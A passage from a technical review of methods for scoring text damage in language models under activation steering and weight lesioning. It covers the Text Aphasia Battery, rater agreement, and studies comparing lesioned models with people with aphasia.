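
The short battery also gave a less detailed profile. Halai and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds a small number of dimensions that account for most of the variation in a set of scores. The extensive tests yielded four dimensions: phonology (the handling of speech sounds), meaning, fluency and executive skill. The Comprehensive Aphasia Test yielded two, which the team interprets as the severity of language problems and the severity of cognitive problems.

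Halai and colleagues then built a quicker battery by using fewer of the extensive tests and halving the longest, and it still yielded all four dimensions. If testing time is limited, a few long tests may therefore preserve more of the profile than many short ones.

### The Text Aphasia Battery

Roll and colleagues adapted the TAB from the QAB with help from speech-language pathologists. They removed the parts that require pictures, a voice or a body, including picture naming, reading aloud and motor speech. Four subtests remain, with five items each.

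| Subtest | Sample item | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Connected text | "Tell me about your first job." | 19 features, each present or absent |
| Word comprehension | "Which one is an animal with a mane?" (six options) | Right or wrong |
| Sentence comprehension | "Are witnesses questioned by police?" | Right or wrong |
| Repetition | "The ambitious journalist discovered where we'd be going." | Exact match |

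Some tasks test different abilities in a model than in a patient. A patient has to hold a spoken sentence in memory to repeat it, whereas a model has the sentence in its prompt. Roll and colleagues therefore treat repetition as a test of whether the model can copy text without paraphrasing or elaborating. Capitals and punctuation count, so a model that answers "House" when asked to repeat "house" fails the item even though its language is fine.

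A five-item subtest can easily miss mild damage. If weak steering made a model answer 10% of the comprehension questions wrongly, the model would still get a perfect score on a five-item subtest 59% of the time (0.9⁵), but on a 50-item subtest only about 0.5% of the time.

Unlike the QAB, the TAB does not subtract the points expected from guessing, so guessing can also inflate scores on its five yes/no questions. The correct answer to three of them is "yes", so a model that always says "yes" scores 60%. A model that answers at random gets at least four right 19% of the time.

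The likely loss of reliability can be estimated from the QAB. If a test with reliability r becomes n times as long, its predicted reliability is

new reliability = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

This gives 0.89 for three times as many sentence comprehension questions, close to the 0.88 that Wilson and colleagues report for the average of three sessions. Cutting the questions from twelve to five gives about 0.52. That prediction is for stroke patients and may not hold for models, but it suggests that a score from one run of the five-question version would poorly predict the score on another set of similar questions.

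Roll and colleagues acknowledge that the items may be too easy. They plan to add harder wrong options and more sentence types, and to balance the yes/no answers.

Harder questions may still miss the damage from steering, because one-word answers, like those on the multiple-choice exam in Izawa and colleagues' experiments, are too short to contain a loop. A steered model could pass both comprehension subtests and fail connected text. That would be a useful result, much like finding that a patient who cannot speak still understands words, but measuring how bad the damage was would still require connected text.

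### Marking the two recipes

Roll and colleagues use Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, to mark the features in connected text. Their prompt contains a definition and an example of each feature, followed by two correctly marked transcripts. Applying those definitions to the two invented recipes gives the following result.

| | Passage A (loop) | Passage B (drift) |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly present | Perseverations; overall communication impairment | Off-topic; meaning unclear; overall communication impairment |
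| Arguable | Retracing; stereotypies; short and simplified utterances | Semantic paraphasias; paragrammatism |
| Absent | The other 14 | The other 14 |

The clear marks distinguish the passages, which most of the coherence measures could do only by scoring the loop as good text. Passage A could have two to five marks and passage B three to five, so a total would not show the difference, just as it does not on the Thought, Language and Communication scale.

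Careful raters can disagree about the arguable marks. Passage A fits retracing, the redundant repetition or revision of a sequence of words, but it also fits perseveration. A rater might also classify "Add the pasta to the water" as a stereotypy, an overlearned phrase that a speaker repeats with ease. In passage B, "weather" could be a semantic paraphasia, a wrong word in place of "water", or it could be paragrammatism, which includes inappropriate combinations of words.

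The automatic scorer also has difficulty with "off-topic". Its instructions tell it to read a transcript passage, and neither worked example includes the question the speaker was answering. The topic of passage B is clear from the mention of pasta, but if a model answered the cooking prompt with a fluent paragraph about boats, a scorer that hadn't seen the prompt would have no reason to mark it off-topic. Neither worked example is marked off-topic, either. Adding the question to the scorer's prompt would be an easy improvement.

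### How far the experts agreed

Roll and colleagues collected 561 text samples to test the scoring, 306 from people with aphasia and 255 from language models with deliberately damaged weights. None came from steered models. Five speech-language pathologists shared the marking, but only 82 samples had more than one rater, so agreement between the experts can be checked only on those 82.

For the 82 samples, the team took a majority vote of the two or three raters as the correct answer. They report three averages of kappa across the features.

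| How the average treats the features | Between experts | Automatic scorer and consensus |
|---|---|---|
| All 19 count equally | 0.061 | 0.794 |
| Features that never occurred are left out | 0.215 | 0.381 |
| Features count in proportion to how often they occurred | 0.286 | 0.255 |

In the first row, the automatic scorer seems far better than the experts because many features never occurred in the consensus. Kappa is undefined when nobody marks a feature, because there is no variation to agree about, so these features did not count toward the experts' average. The scorer never marked them either, and each of those matches counted as a perfect 1.

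The size of the effect is easy to reproduce. Suppose that 13 of the 19 features never occurred. The averages for all 19 would then be

experts: (6 × 0.215 + 13 × 0) / 19 = 0.07

automatic scorer: (6 × 0.381 + 13 × 1) / 19 = 0.80

These are close to the published 0.061 and 0.794. The validation therefore seems to have tested recognition of only about six of the 19 features. For the rest, it shows at most that the scorer reported no faults where the experts found none.

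Roll and colleagues prefer the average weighted by how often each feature occurs, so perseverations, found in 34% of samples, count 17 times as much as a feature found in 2%. This removes the distortion from absent features but makes the result depend heavily on a few common ones. The weighting also affects whether the scorer's figure or the experts' is higher, since the scorer's is higher if absent features are simply left out.

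The claim that the automatic scorer is about as reliable as the experts rests on the weighted figures, 0.286 and 0.255. The comparison slightly favours the scorer, because a majority vote of three people is usually steadier than one person's marks. A fairer test would also compare each expert with the consensus of the others. The experts agree only weakly with each other, so matching them is only weak evidence that the scorer is reliable, as with the AxBench judge.

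Dividing one judgement into 19 seems to have reduced agreement, even among specialists. Macocco and colleagues obtained a weighted kappa of 0.62 for a single fluency score, but their texts and raters were different, so the gap between the studies does not measure the size of the reduction. Chong and colleagues' results also suggest that the number of categories is not the only cause.

Roll and colleagues attribute low agreement between raters to the difficulty of spotting subtle faults in text without tone of voice or gesture. Cong and colleagues give a similar explanation for low agreement in a related task, where people tried to tell real agrammatic utterances (those with missing grammatical words or endings) from ones written by a language model. Letting raters hear the recordings might help with patients' speech, but model output has no sound, so raters would have to judge it from the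 text alone.

Roll and colleagues propose giving raters more of the surrounding text, writing more explicit guidelines with more examples, and training raters together before they start. The training would probably have to include discussion, since seeing the expert scores did not help Chong and colleagues' students. In the meantime, Roll and colleagues recommend automatic scoring as a screening tool, with experts reviewing the results.

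### From five points to yes or no

The TAB replaced APROCSA's five-point scale with a choice between present and absent. This can lower agreement even if the raters are just as careful. For example, two raters who never differ by more than one point on perseveration can still disagree about whether it is present, because one point can separate absent from present.

| Text | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
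|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Rater 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The raters' ICC is 0.90 on the five-point scale. If every score above 0 counts as "present", they agree on six texts out of ten and kappa is only 0.17. This conversion turns small differences between 0 and 1 into complete disagreements and ignores the raters' close agreement on how severe the worst texts are. Part of the gap between APROCSA's reliability figures and the TAB's may therefore come from the scale rather than the raters.

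Mild damage is the hardest to score with the TAB because its definitions make no allowance for normal lapses. A rater has to decide whether one unnecessary repetition in a good answer counts as perseveration. On APROCSA, a score of 0 also includes anything within the normal range, because healthy speakers sometimes repeat themselves or lose their thread.

Yes-or-no scoring also discards severity. A recipe that repeats an instruction three times and one that repeats it fifty times both score 1 for perseveration. Researchers could recover some of the gradation by generating many answers at each steering strength and reporting the percentage that perseverate, but this would only measure how often the model repeats itself, not how severely. An automatic scorer could use the original five-point scale almost as easily, though someone would first have to check its ratings against those of trained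 raters.

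## Experiments that damage model weights and score the result clinically

The language models in the Text Aphasia Battery's validation sample had deliberately damaged weights. This damage, called lesioning, is a good test of clinical scoring because the researcher chooses which part of the model to break and can check whether the scores reflect that choice.

In the largest lesioning experiment, scores on the TAB battery distinguished damage to one part of a model from damage to another only when averaged over many lesions. Researchers disagree about whether the damaged models resemble patients, in large part because some describe typical lesions while others search for the lesion that best fits each patient.

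### Early experiments on GPT-2

GPT-D (2022) is a copy of GPT-2, a small language model, that its developers damaged to help detect dementia from speech transcripts. They set half of the values in part of the attention mechanism to zero, across several layers, and compared how predictable each transcript was to the damaged and intact models. The best version classified 85% of the test participants correctly. Its own text was also more repetitive than the intact model's, with a type-token ratio of 50% compared with 72%, even though the developers had penalised repeated words in both.

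Larger models tolerate this kind of damage better. In *Too Big to Fail*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2024) removed attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, from GPT-2 models of different sizes. The larger models had to lose a disproportionately larger share of their heads to degrade as much as the smaller ones.

### Breaking one matrix at a time

In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) used the TAB on five models of about a billion parameters each, from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. Each layer of these models has two main parts, attention and a feed-forward network. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. Its query and key matrices determine which of those tokens matter, and its value and output matrices determine what information they contribute. The feed-forward network then processes each token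 separately, using its gate, up and down matrices.

The team damaged one of these seven matrices in one layer at a time, by setting randomly chosen weights to zero:

damaged weight = m × original weight, where m is 0 with probability s and 1 otherwise

A severity (s) of 0.25 removes about a quarter of the matrix, and a severity of 1 removes all of it. Each damaged model answered 20 TAB prompts using greedy decoding, always choosing the most likely next token, with at most 80 tokens per answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash then marked 21 symptoms as present or absent in 112,426 answers. Many of these were repeated runs, and removing duplicates left 44,527 answers for the main comparisons.

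The damaged models failed in different ways. A Gemma model was asked to describe a scene in which a boy pushes a girl. With no key matrix in one layer, it wrote "The boy is pushing the girl" over and over. With no gate matrix in its first layer, it wrote only "the". With no up matrix in its ninth layer, it wrote grammatical but empty sentences such as "The boy has a thing." A judge would probably rate all three low, whereas the TAB classified the first as perseveration, the second as a stereotypy and the third as unclear in meaning.

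### Attention damage and feed-forward damage

Damaging the attention part of a layer produced about as many symptoms as damaging the feed-forward part. Answers averaged 1.35 symptoms after attention damage and 1.45 after feed-forward damage. At least one symptom appeared in 56.8% of answers after attention damage and 59.4% after feed-forward damage.

The mix of symptoms differed more clearly. Roll and colleagues treat the rates of all 21 symptoms as a profile and measure the distance between two profiles as

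distance = √[(f₁ − a₁)² + (f₂ − a₂)² + … + (f₂₁ − a₂₁)²]

where f and a are the rates of each symptom after feed-forward and attention damage. The distance was 3.73 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.45 to 5.66. When the team removed whole matrices, it rose to 8.05 points. A difference remained after they matched lesions that produced answers of similar length or similar numbers of symptoms, so feed-forward lesions are not simply stronger versions of attention lesions.

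Answers with unclear meaning were 2.72 points more common after feed-forward damage than after attention damage, and this symptom accounts for about 53% of the squared distance (2.72² / 3.73²). Among the eight largest differences, only this one and false starts, at 0.98 points, were statistically significant after correction for testing 21 symptoms. The result for false starts fits poorly with the team's summary that attention damage has more effect on fluency, because they class false starts as a fluency symptom and these were more common after feed-forward damage.

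A distance of 3.73 points is also small in practice, about the same as the typical change from one level of severity to the next. A classifier trained on the profiles from some models and tested on another identified the damaged part with a balanced accuracy of 55.3%, where guessing would give 50%. So the TAB can show that two large groups of lesions differ, but a single profile gives very little information about which part of the model is damaged.

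Repeating a lesion gives a rough idea of how much of a profile is noise, because a lesion at a severity of 0.75 removes weights at random. In 480 answers from the Gemma model, the profiles for key lesions and feed-forward lesions were 17.3 points apart on average. Profiles for the same lesion with a different random choice of weights were 13.5 points apart, so most of the distance between any two individual profiles could be due to chance.

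Much of the difference between attention damage and feed-forward damage can also be detected without clinical scoring. Ten simple text features, such as the proportion of different words and the amount of repetition, also distinguished the two. After the team statistically removed the effects of length, word variety and repetition, the distance between TAB profiles fell from 3.73 to 2.10 points (p = 0.044). The remaining distance is modest evidence that the battery measures something beyond those three features.

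The TAB was poor at showing how severe the damage was. When Roll and colleagues removed the key matrices from the first 13 of the Gemma model's 26 layers, its answers shrank to about a tenth of their usual length, and a scorer found at least one symptom in 80% of them. When the team instead removed the same number of weights at random, the answers kept their normal length, and 83% had at least one symptom. Removing the gate matrices from those 13 layers left only punctuation, which the team concedes the TAB describes poorly. For text this badly damaged, they recommend using length and word variety instead.

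### Depth, instruction tuning and model size

The type of symptom depended on which layer was damaged. Most of the semantic and syntactic symptoms, such as unclear meaning and missing function words, peaked after damage to early layers. Invented spellings, false starts and similar symptoms peaked after damage about 60% of the way through the model. Roll and colleagues speculate that early layers determine the content of the text and later ones determine the form of the words.

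Each symptom's curve was scaled to its own maximum, so a clear peak can come from very few cases. Phonological symptoms, which affect the form of a word, each occurred in only 0.2% of answers on average. Damage to the last 30% of the layers had almost no effect on any symptom.

Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, reduced the number of symptoms by 81%. The relative frequencies of the symptoms changed much less, with an average correlation of 0.857 between tuned and untuned versions of the same model.

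In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, damaging a single layer produced no detectable symptoms. This could mean that the larger model compensated or that the TAB missed mild harm. A separate 20-question test of grammar and meaning also found no loss, which slightly favours compensation. When the team damaged several layers at once, removing a quarter of the gate weights made 41% of answers loop, compared with 2% for the key weights. These results fit Li and colleagues' finding that larger models are harder to break, so profiles from billion-parameter models may not predict how a much larger one fails.

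### How the damaged models compare with people

Roll and colleagues also had Gemini mark 19 of the symptoms, leaving out two that concern pauses, in 6,000 responses from AphasiaBank. There were 1,000 responses for each of five types of aphasia and 1,000 from healthy speakers. The rates for people in this table include the healthy speakers, so patients alone probably had higher rates of most symptoms.

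| Symptom | People | Lesioned models |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |
| Off-topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| Meaning unclear | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Anomia (trouble finding words) | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |

Listeners recognise anomia partly from hesitations and restarts, as when one patient says, "she dropped the the slipper". A model always has a most likely next token, so it rarely produces text that looks like a search for a word, which explains the near absence of anomia.

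The high rate of loops is harder to attribute to the lesions, because intact models looped too. In a narrower comparison, the team used only people's stories and the models' answers to the connected-text prompts. Each figure is the average rate of the symptoms in its category.

| Category | Intact models | Lesioned models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loops, stereotypies and off-topic text | 32.3% | 33.4% | 14.2% |
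| Semantic | 4.4% | 4.3% | 18.3% |
| Syntactic | 1.1% | 1.3% | 17.7% |
| Fluency | 0.0% | 1.3% | 15.0% |
| Phonological | 0.0% | 0.1% | 4.6% |

On these averages, lesioned models are barely distinguishable from intact ones. Many of the lesions were mild or in late layers, where they had little effect, and averaging them with the severe ones hides the worst damage. But the difference between the models and people mainly reflects how small models write under greedy decoding. The estimate for intact models is also less reliable than its 7,980 answers suggest, because five models answering five prompts with deterministic decoding should produce only a few dozen different texts.

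The models' excess of loops and off-topic text may not hold for other models either. The team resampled the models and the human collections to see how much the result depended on them, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from 41.3 points higher in models to 2.2 points higher in people. The evidence that people had more semantic, syntactic, fluency and phonological symptoms was much stronger.

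Symptoms also cluster differently in lesioned models than in patients. Clinicians recognise types of aphasia by the symptoms that tend to occur together. Roll and colleagues measured this clustering with phi, the correlation between two yes-or-no variables, on the 561 texts that speech-language pathologists had marked for the TAB's validation. In the human texts, 33 pairs of symptoms had a phi above 0.2, compared with three in the texts from lesioned models. Fifty of the 306 human texts fitted the team's template for a classical syndrome, but none of the 255 model texts did.

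The gap between 33 pairs and three is partly due to how rare most symptoms are in models. Nineteen symptoms form 171 possible pairs, but a symptom that never occurs cannot correlate with any other, which removes 18 pairs. The low count therefore repeats some of the information in the symptom rates. The experts also did not agree well when scoring many of these symptoms, as the TAB's kappa values showed.

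### Changing the scorer and the decoding

Attention and feed-forward damage still differed when a second model scored the answers, but the details of how they differed changed. Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, rescored 300 answers for ten symptoms. It gave the same mark as Gemini 93.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.455. On a balanced set of lesions, the distance between key and feed-forward profiles was 9.86 points with Gemma's marks and 9.16 with Gemini's.

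However, the two scorers attributed that distance to different symptoms. The cosine between their sets of differences was −0.38, so symptoms that one scorer found more often after feed-forward damage tended to be ones the other found more often after attention damage. A Qwen model did even worse. Its agreement with Gemini on 500 answers was barely better than chance, with a weighted kappa of 0.026.

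A profile is useful because it names the faults, but the faults named here depended on the scorer. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a finer-grained description of steering damage. Roll and colleagues accept this and treat individual symptoms as descriptions under one fixed scorer, not as facts about the model. Restricting the analysis to the 11 symptoms with the highest expert agreement reduced the distance between attention and feed-forward profiles to 1.54 points, which was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.052).

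The decoding method also affected the results. The team repeated some of the Gemma lesions with a repetition penalty and nucleus sampling, which picks at random from the more likely tokens. The profiles for gate and up lesions stayed fairly similar to those from greedy decoding, with cosine similarities of 0.68 and 0.67, but the profile for key lesions changed almost completely (0.07). In a wider test of decoding settings, loops after gate damage disappeared at the same temperature and repetition penalty.

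The limited resemblance to patients also disappeared with sampling. Under greedy decoding, pairs of symptoms that clustered in people tended to cluster in models too, with a correlation of 0.373 between the two patterns, compared with 0.035 under sampling. Two labs could therefore steer the same model in the same way and report different clinical profiles only because they decoded its text differently.

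### Aiming the damage at types of aphasia

Other researchers report that damaged models do resemble patients. In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce two classical types of aphasia. People with Broca's aphasia speak in short, effortful phrases with missing grammar, and people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense.

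Wang and colleagues used two related models, OLMo and OLMoE. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to eight of the 64 small networks, called experts, in each layer. The team fine-tuned each model on transcripts from patients with each type of aphasia and recorded which components contributed most to the learning. They then overwrote up to 2% of those components in the original model with random weights and tested it on the Western Aphasia Battery questions that can be given as text.

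Scores fell steadily as the damage increased, and targeted damage lowered them more than random damage of the same size. This shows that the method finds important components, but not that they are specifically linked to aphasia, because components that matter for learning any kind of speech would also rank highly. Fine-tuning on healthy speakers' transcripts, ranking the components in the same way, and damaging the top ones would be a stronger control than random damage.

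The clinical cut-off is less informative than it looks. An Aphasia Quotient below 93.8 counts as aphasia, and the intact models scored between 93.97 and 94.82. They were at most about one point above the cut-off, so almost any loss of ability would put them in the clinical range.

In OLMoE, the Wernicke lesions lowered the quotient faster than the Broca lesions, and in OLMo the two curves converged. Since the quotient measures only severity, neither result shows that a model had the symptoms of the intended type. A separate classifier recognised 80% to 95% of texts as the intended type, but those texts came from the fine-tuned models, not the lesioned ones. The direct evidence from lesioned models is a few short answers to one question, "How are you today?" OLMoE answered "Yes" after Broca damage, and OLMo answered "You are not an AI model" after Wernicke damage. These answers fit the two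 types, but so few could fit by chance.

The same group had lesioned mixture-of-experts models before, in *Bridging Brains and Models* (2025), where retraining the surviving components partly restored the models' language.

*Finding Modularity in Large Language Models* (Wang and Li, 2025) compares a lesioned Chinese model's descriptions of a picture with those of 51 patients. Wang and Li measured resemblance with BLEU-1, which counts shared words, and BERTScore, which compares embeddings. Damage to single layers or attention heads produced text closer to Wernicke's aphasia than to Broca's, and they conclude that Broca's aphasia is harder to simulate.

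The absolute overlap was low, with average BLEU-1 scores of 0.06 to 0.09 out of 1. Some lesions counted as similar to global aphasia, a severe impairment of all language abilities, although they made the model print strings of random symbols. Patients do not talk like that, so this similarity score is a weak test.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) shows how much a result can depend on the task. Disabling nine attention heads in GPT-2 XL was enough to reach the study's target for aphasia on the Cinderella story, but the damaged model answered 10 of the TAB's 15 short questions correctly, one more than the intact model. Four intact Pythia models answered only 6 to 10 correctly, so a low score on these questions does not prove that a model is damaged.

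### Matching 278 patients by search

Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), a different group from the developers of SteerScope, make the most striking claim of resemblance between damaged models and people with aphasia in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*. They compared LLaVA 1.6, a model that accepts images, with 278 people with aphasia on the Philadelphia Naming Test, which involves naming 175 pictures.

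Each response falls into one of seven categories. For a picture of a butterfly, "moth" is a semantic error, "buttercup" is a formal error because it is similar only in sound, and "dragonfly" is a mixed error because it is similar in both meaning and sound. "Table" is an unrelated error, and "flitterfly" is a neologism, or invented word. The other two categories are correct answers and failures to respond.

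Instead of removing weights, Yang and colleagues added noise in proportion to each weight:

w ← w × (1 + ε), where ε is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

They varied the layer (40 options), the proportion of the layer affected (10 options) and the amount of noise σ (10 options), which gives 4,000 settings. They ran each setting with 50 random seeds, producing 200,000 damaged models. A patient and a model matched in a category if their counts differed by no more than two standard deviations of the normal variation between two test sessions.

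For 79.5% of patients, at least one damaged model matched in all seven categories, and for 97.8% at least one matched in six. These figures depend heavily on the search. If a randomly chosen setting has a probability p of matching a patient, and the settings are independent, the chance that at least one of n settings matches is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each setting has a 0.001 chance of matching (p) and the search covers 4,000 independent settings (n), the chance of at least one match is 98%. The real chance is lower because neighbouring settings behave alike. Still, a high rate of matches after a long search can occur even when the rate for any one setting is very low. In the results, the match rate falls as the search narrows.

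| How the team chose the damaged model | Six or more categories | All seven |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 4,000 settings and 50 seeds | 97.8% | 79.5% |
| Best of 4,000 settings within one seed, averaged over seeds | 90.9% | 65.9% |
| Median over 50 seeds at the setting chosen in the first row | 55.8% | 37.4% |
| Best of five random settings | 34.9% | Not reported |
| One random setting | 13.4% | Not reported |

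Even the 37.4% benefits from selection, because the team had already picked each patient's setting for its best result.

The tolerances were also wide for some categories. A difference of up to about 23 neologisms counted as a match, but the average patient produced 14. A model that never invented a word would therefore match the average patient in that category.

Yang and colleagues used a simulation to test whether the matches could arise by chance. They drew five real settings at random, checked whether any matched each patient, and did the same with five artificial profiles generated from the model's overall statistics. The real settings matched at least six categories for 34.9% of patients, and the artificial profiles did so for 25.8%. For at least five categories, the rates were 62.7% and 63.4%, so the real settings had no advantage.

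This rules out one simple explanation, that the artificial profiles would match six categories as often as the real model. The meaning of the model's remaining advantage is unclear because the paper describes the artificial profiles inconsistently. The main text says they ignore correlations between categories, which would make the advantage evidence that the model combines errors somewhat as patients do. The supplement says they come from a multivariate normal distribution that preserves those correlations. Such a distribution can produce impossible profiles, including ones with negative counts, which might put the artificial profiles at a disadvantage.

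Neither version tests the 79.5%. The simulation compares five draws with five draws, and the supplement calls the full search "a separate analysis". The significance test for the 97.8% compares the full search with a single random draw, which is unfair because the full search has more chances to find a match. A fair baseline would come from searching an equally large collection of artificial profiles. Another good test would be to choose each patient's setting using half of the pictures and check whether it still matched on the other half.

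The search also doesn't identify a unique setting for each patient. For six example patients, the team compared the setting with the best single result to the one with the best median. The two settings differed for every patient, yet both matched at least six categories. A patient's setting therefore can't be taken to describe what is wrong with that patient, and the team doesn't claim that it does.

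The failures are perhaps more informative than the matches. Formal errors made up at most about 8% of the model's responses, even in the most susceptible layer, but averaged 38% among patients who mainly made such errors. Four of the six patients without a match in at least six categories were in that group. Yang and colleagues explain that the model does not organise its vocabulary by sound, so damage tends to produce nonsense strings instead of similar-sounding real words.

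### Why the two sides can both be right

Roll and colleagues describe the typical behavior of damaged models, whereas Yang and colleagues show what at least one damaged model can do. A large collection of damaged models could easily include a good match for most patients even if the typical model resembled none of them.

The tasks differ too. Yang and colleagues asked for one-word answers, so their test could not have detected the loops and changes of topic that most visibly distinguished models from people in the longer TAB answers.

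The method of damage also affects the result. In an early comparison on 81 patients, Yang and colleagues matched all seven categories for 64.3% of patients when they damaged the weights with noise, but only 35.5% when they set weights to zero. Roll and colleagues set weights to zero, which may have made their models look less like patients than noise would have. They also tried setting the weights to the matrix's average value instead, but that average was so close to zero that the lesion hardly changed.

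Roll and colleagues did find some resemblance to aphasia. The profile for key lesions had a cosine similarity of 0.81 with that of people with anomic aphasia, whose main difficulty is finding words. This was the only similarity that remained significant after correction across the whole comparison. But the profile for key lesions also had a cosine similarity of 0.70 with that of healthy speakers, higher than with any other type of aphasia.

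For measuring steering, having stable scores that distinguish between faults matters more than whether damaged models resemble patients. A clinical checklist could accurately describe a loop in a model's text even if no patient ever looped that way. Resemblance matters if a researcher wants to name a syndrome, but the evidence does not support doing that for models.

### From damaged weights to steered activations

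None of these experiments involved steering. Roll and colleagues note that they changed only weight matrices and did not intervene on activations in the residual stream, which is where steering acts.

The difference can be written down. A feed-forward network adds an update f(h) to the residual stream h. Removing its entire down matrix makes that update zero, so the lesion has the effect of subtracting f(h):

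lesion: h ← h + f(h) − f(h) = h

steering: h ← h + αv

The update that a lesion removes is different for every token and has no particular subject, whereas the steering vector v is usually the same at every token and points towards a chosen trait. A lesioned model may therefore keep repeating a common word such as "the", while a steered model repeats words related to the trait, as Jeong's Gemma model did with "contentment". The TAB could mark both as perseveration without recording which kind of word was repeated.

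Roll and colleagues measured how far some lesions moved the residual stream in the final layer, to compare lesions of equal size. Researchers could use the same measure to find a steering strength that moves the residual stream equally far, then score the steered and lesioned models' answers with the same battery, scorer and decoding settings. If the profiles still differed, the cause would have to be the kind of intervention and not just its size.

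## Experiments that break steering damage into separate text properties

The lesioning experiments used clinical tests but no steering. Several steering experiments score separate properties of the text, such as repetition or ambiguity, with measures that have no clinical origin.

These experiments provide good evidence that steering damages text in several distinct ways and that perplexity misses much of the damage. They provide little evidence on whether separate scores are more reliable than a judge's rating. No published study appears to have scored steered text with both an established clinical instrument and a judge.

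### Choosing 15 dimensions

Adarsh and colleagues provide the most detailed breakdown of steering damage. They steered three instruction-tuned models of 8 or 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 2) on 11 datasets containing 8,284 questions. Each question offers two opposed options, such as a small reward now or a larger one later. The team compared each model's unsteered answers with its answers at eight steering strengths, four in each direction.

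A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared 288 pairs of steered and unsteered answers to find properties to measure. It named 1,028 differences, many of them duplicates. One person merged similar names and dropped uncommon ones, which left 26 dimensions. DeepSeek then scored answers on each dimension as 0 (absent), 1 (moderate) or 2 (strong).

A human annotator scored 120 pairs on the same 26 dimensions. For 23 of the dimensions, the team calculated a weighted kappa, which measures how closely the annotator and the judge agreed on whether steering had raised or lowered the score. They kept the 12 dimensions with a kappa of at least 0.41, a conventional threshold for moderate agreement. The average kappa for these 12 was 0.48.

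Kappa averaged only 0.36 across all 23 dimensions, and the 12 look better partly because the team selected them on the same 120 pairs. With so few pairs, a kappa near 0.4 has a margin of error of roughly ±0.15, so chance probably decided which borderline dimensions were kept. For example, the team kept emotional tone at 0.41 but dropped use of examples at 0.39.

The annotator and the judge usually agreed less about the scores themselves than about the direction of change.

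| Dimension | Kappa for direction of change | Kappa for score (0, 1 or 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Claims supported by evidence | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Reasoning depth | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Formality | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Repetition | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| Self-reference | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| Information density (dropped) | 0.16 | 0.06 |

Only five of the 12 dimensions would have passed the 0.41 threshold on the scores themselves. The two raters agreed moderately well on whether steering had made an answer more repetitive, but poorly on how repetitive it was. Information density, the proportion of words that carry content, is the closest of the 26 dimensions to the percentage of correct information units (CIUs). The judge had a one-sentence definition instead of the detailed clinical rules, so the low kappas for information density are not evidence against CIUs.

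The other three dimensions, ambiguity, contradiction and metaphor, appeared in fewer than 15% of the pairs. For these, the team replaced ordinary kappa with a version called PABAK, which fixes chance agreement in advance. With three possible outcomes (higher, lower or unchanged), it is

PABAK = (observed agreement − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3)

The results for direction of change were much higher than 0.48, at 0.86 to 0.88, mostly because ambiguity was rare. A judge that never noticed any would still agree with the annotator on about 85% of the pairs, for a PABAK of about 0.78.

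Only one person annotated the pairs, so how well two people would agree on these definitions is unknown. The dimensions came from a language model's descriptions, not from a clinical instrument. Repetition resembles perseveration, and ambiguity resembles the Text Aphasia Battery's "meaning unclear", but none of the 26 dimensions covers grammar, wrong words or going off topic.

The two recipes would still score differently on the list. Passage A, the loop, would score 2 for repetition. Passage B, which drifts to a harbour, would score 2 for metaphor and probably 2 for ambiguity. But a good poem about cooking might well get the same scores as passage B, because the list has no item for whether the text stopped being a recipe.

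### What changed under steering

Adarsh and colleagues ran a separate significance test for each combination of model, dataset and dimension. After correction for multiple testing, 424 of the 495 tests (86%) showed a significant shift.

That count is weak evidence about the size of the shifts. The larger datasets have 1,000 questions with eight steered answers each, so one test could include thousands of pairs and detect a tiny change. The test also assumes that the pairs are independent, but the eight pairs for each question share one unsteered answer.

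Ambiguity and contradiction rose most consistently, with significant increases in 94% and 91% of their tests, compared with 76% for metaphor. The team also measured how consistently the scores moved in one direction, ignoring pairs with no change. Ambiguity averaged about 0.80 on a scale where 1 means that every change was an increase and 0 means that increases and decreases balanced. This implies that roughly 90% of the change was upward, though ambiguity was still rare.

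One steered Llama answer includes the words "I must choose option (B) Yes is not correct in this case", which leaves its choice unclear. A judge might also give this answer a lower rating, but the ambiguity score identifies the specific fault.

Repetition increased in 61% of the tests, mostly in Qwen and Gemma. In one case, Qwen repeated the same sentence about breaking rules about a dozen times. Other dimensions increased in some models and decreased in others. For example, steering increased reasoning depth in Qwen but reduced it in Llama and Gemma.

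Some of the shifts occur because steering changes how the model responds to a request, not because it damages the text. When a user asked Gemma to speak only in riddles, the unsteered model agreed and the steered model refused. The score for evaluative language rose from 0 to 2 because the refusal described clear information as helpful. Such changes affect scores on clinical checklists less because most checklist items are faults, whereas evaluative language and formality are matters of style.

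The dimensions seem to measure different things. The highest correlation between any two was 0.52, and no dimension correlated with perplexity above 0.38. Some scores correlated more strongly with answer length, up to about 0.6, so differences in length could explain part of a shift in those scores.

### Correcting one dimension at a time

If the dimensions are really separate, it should be possible to change one without disturbing the others. Adarsh and colleagues tested this by adding a second vector during steering. For formality, they averaged the activations for unsteered answers that scored 2 and subtracted the average for those that scored 0. Calling the result d, the corrected steering is

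h ← h + αv + sβd

where s is +1 to add formality or −1 to remove it, and β sets the strength of the correction in proportion to the size of α.

They tried this on six dimensions, using only answers whose score changed from 0 to 2 or from 2 to 0 under steering. The correction restored the unsteered score in 78% of 11,833 cases.

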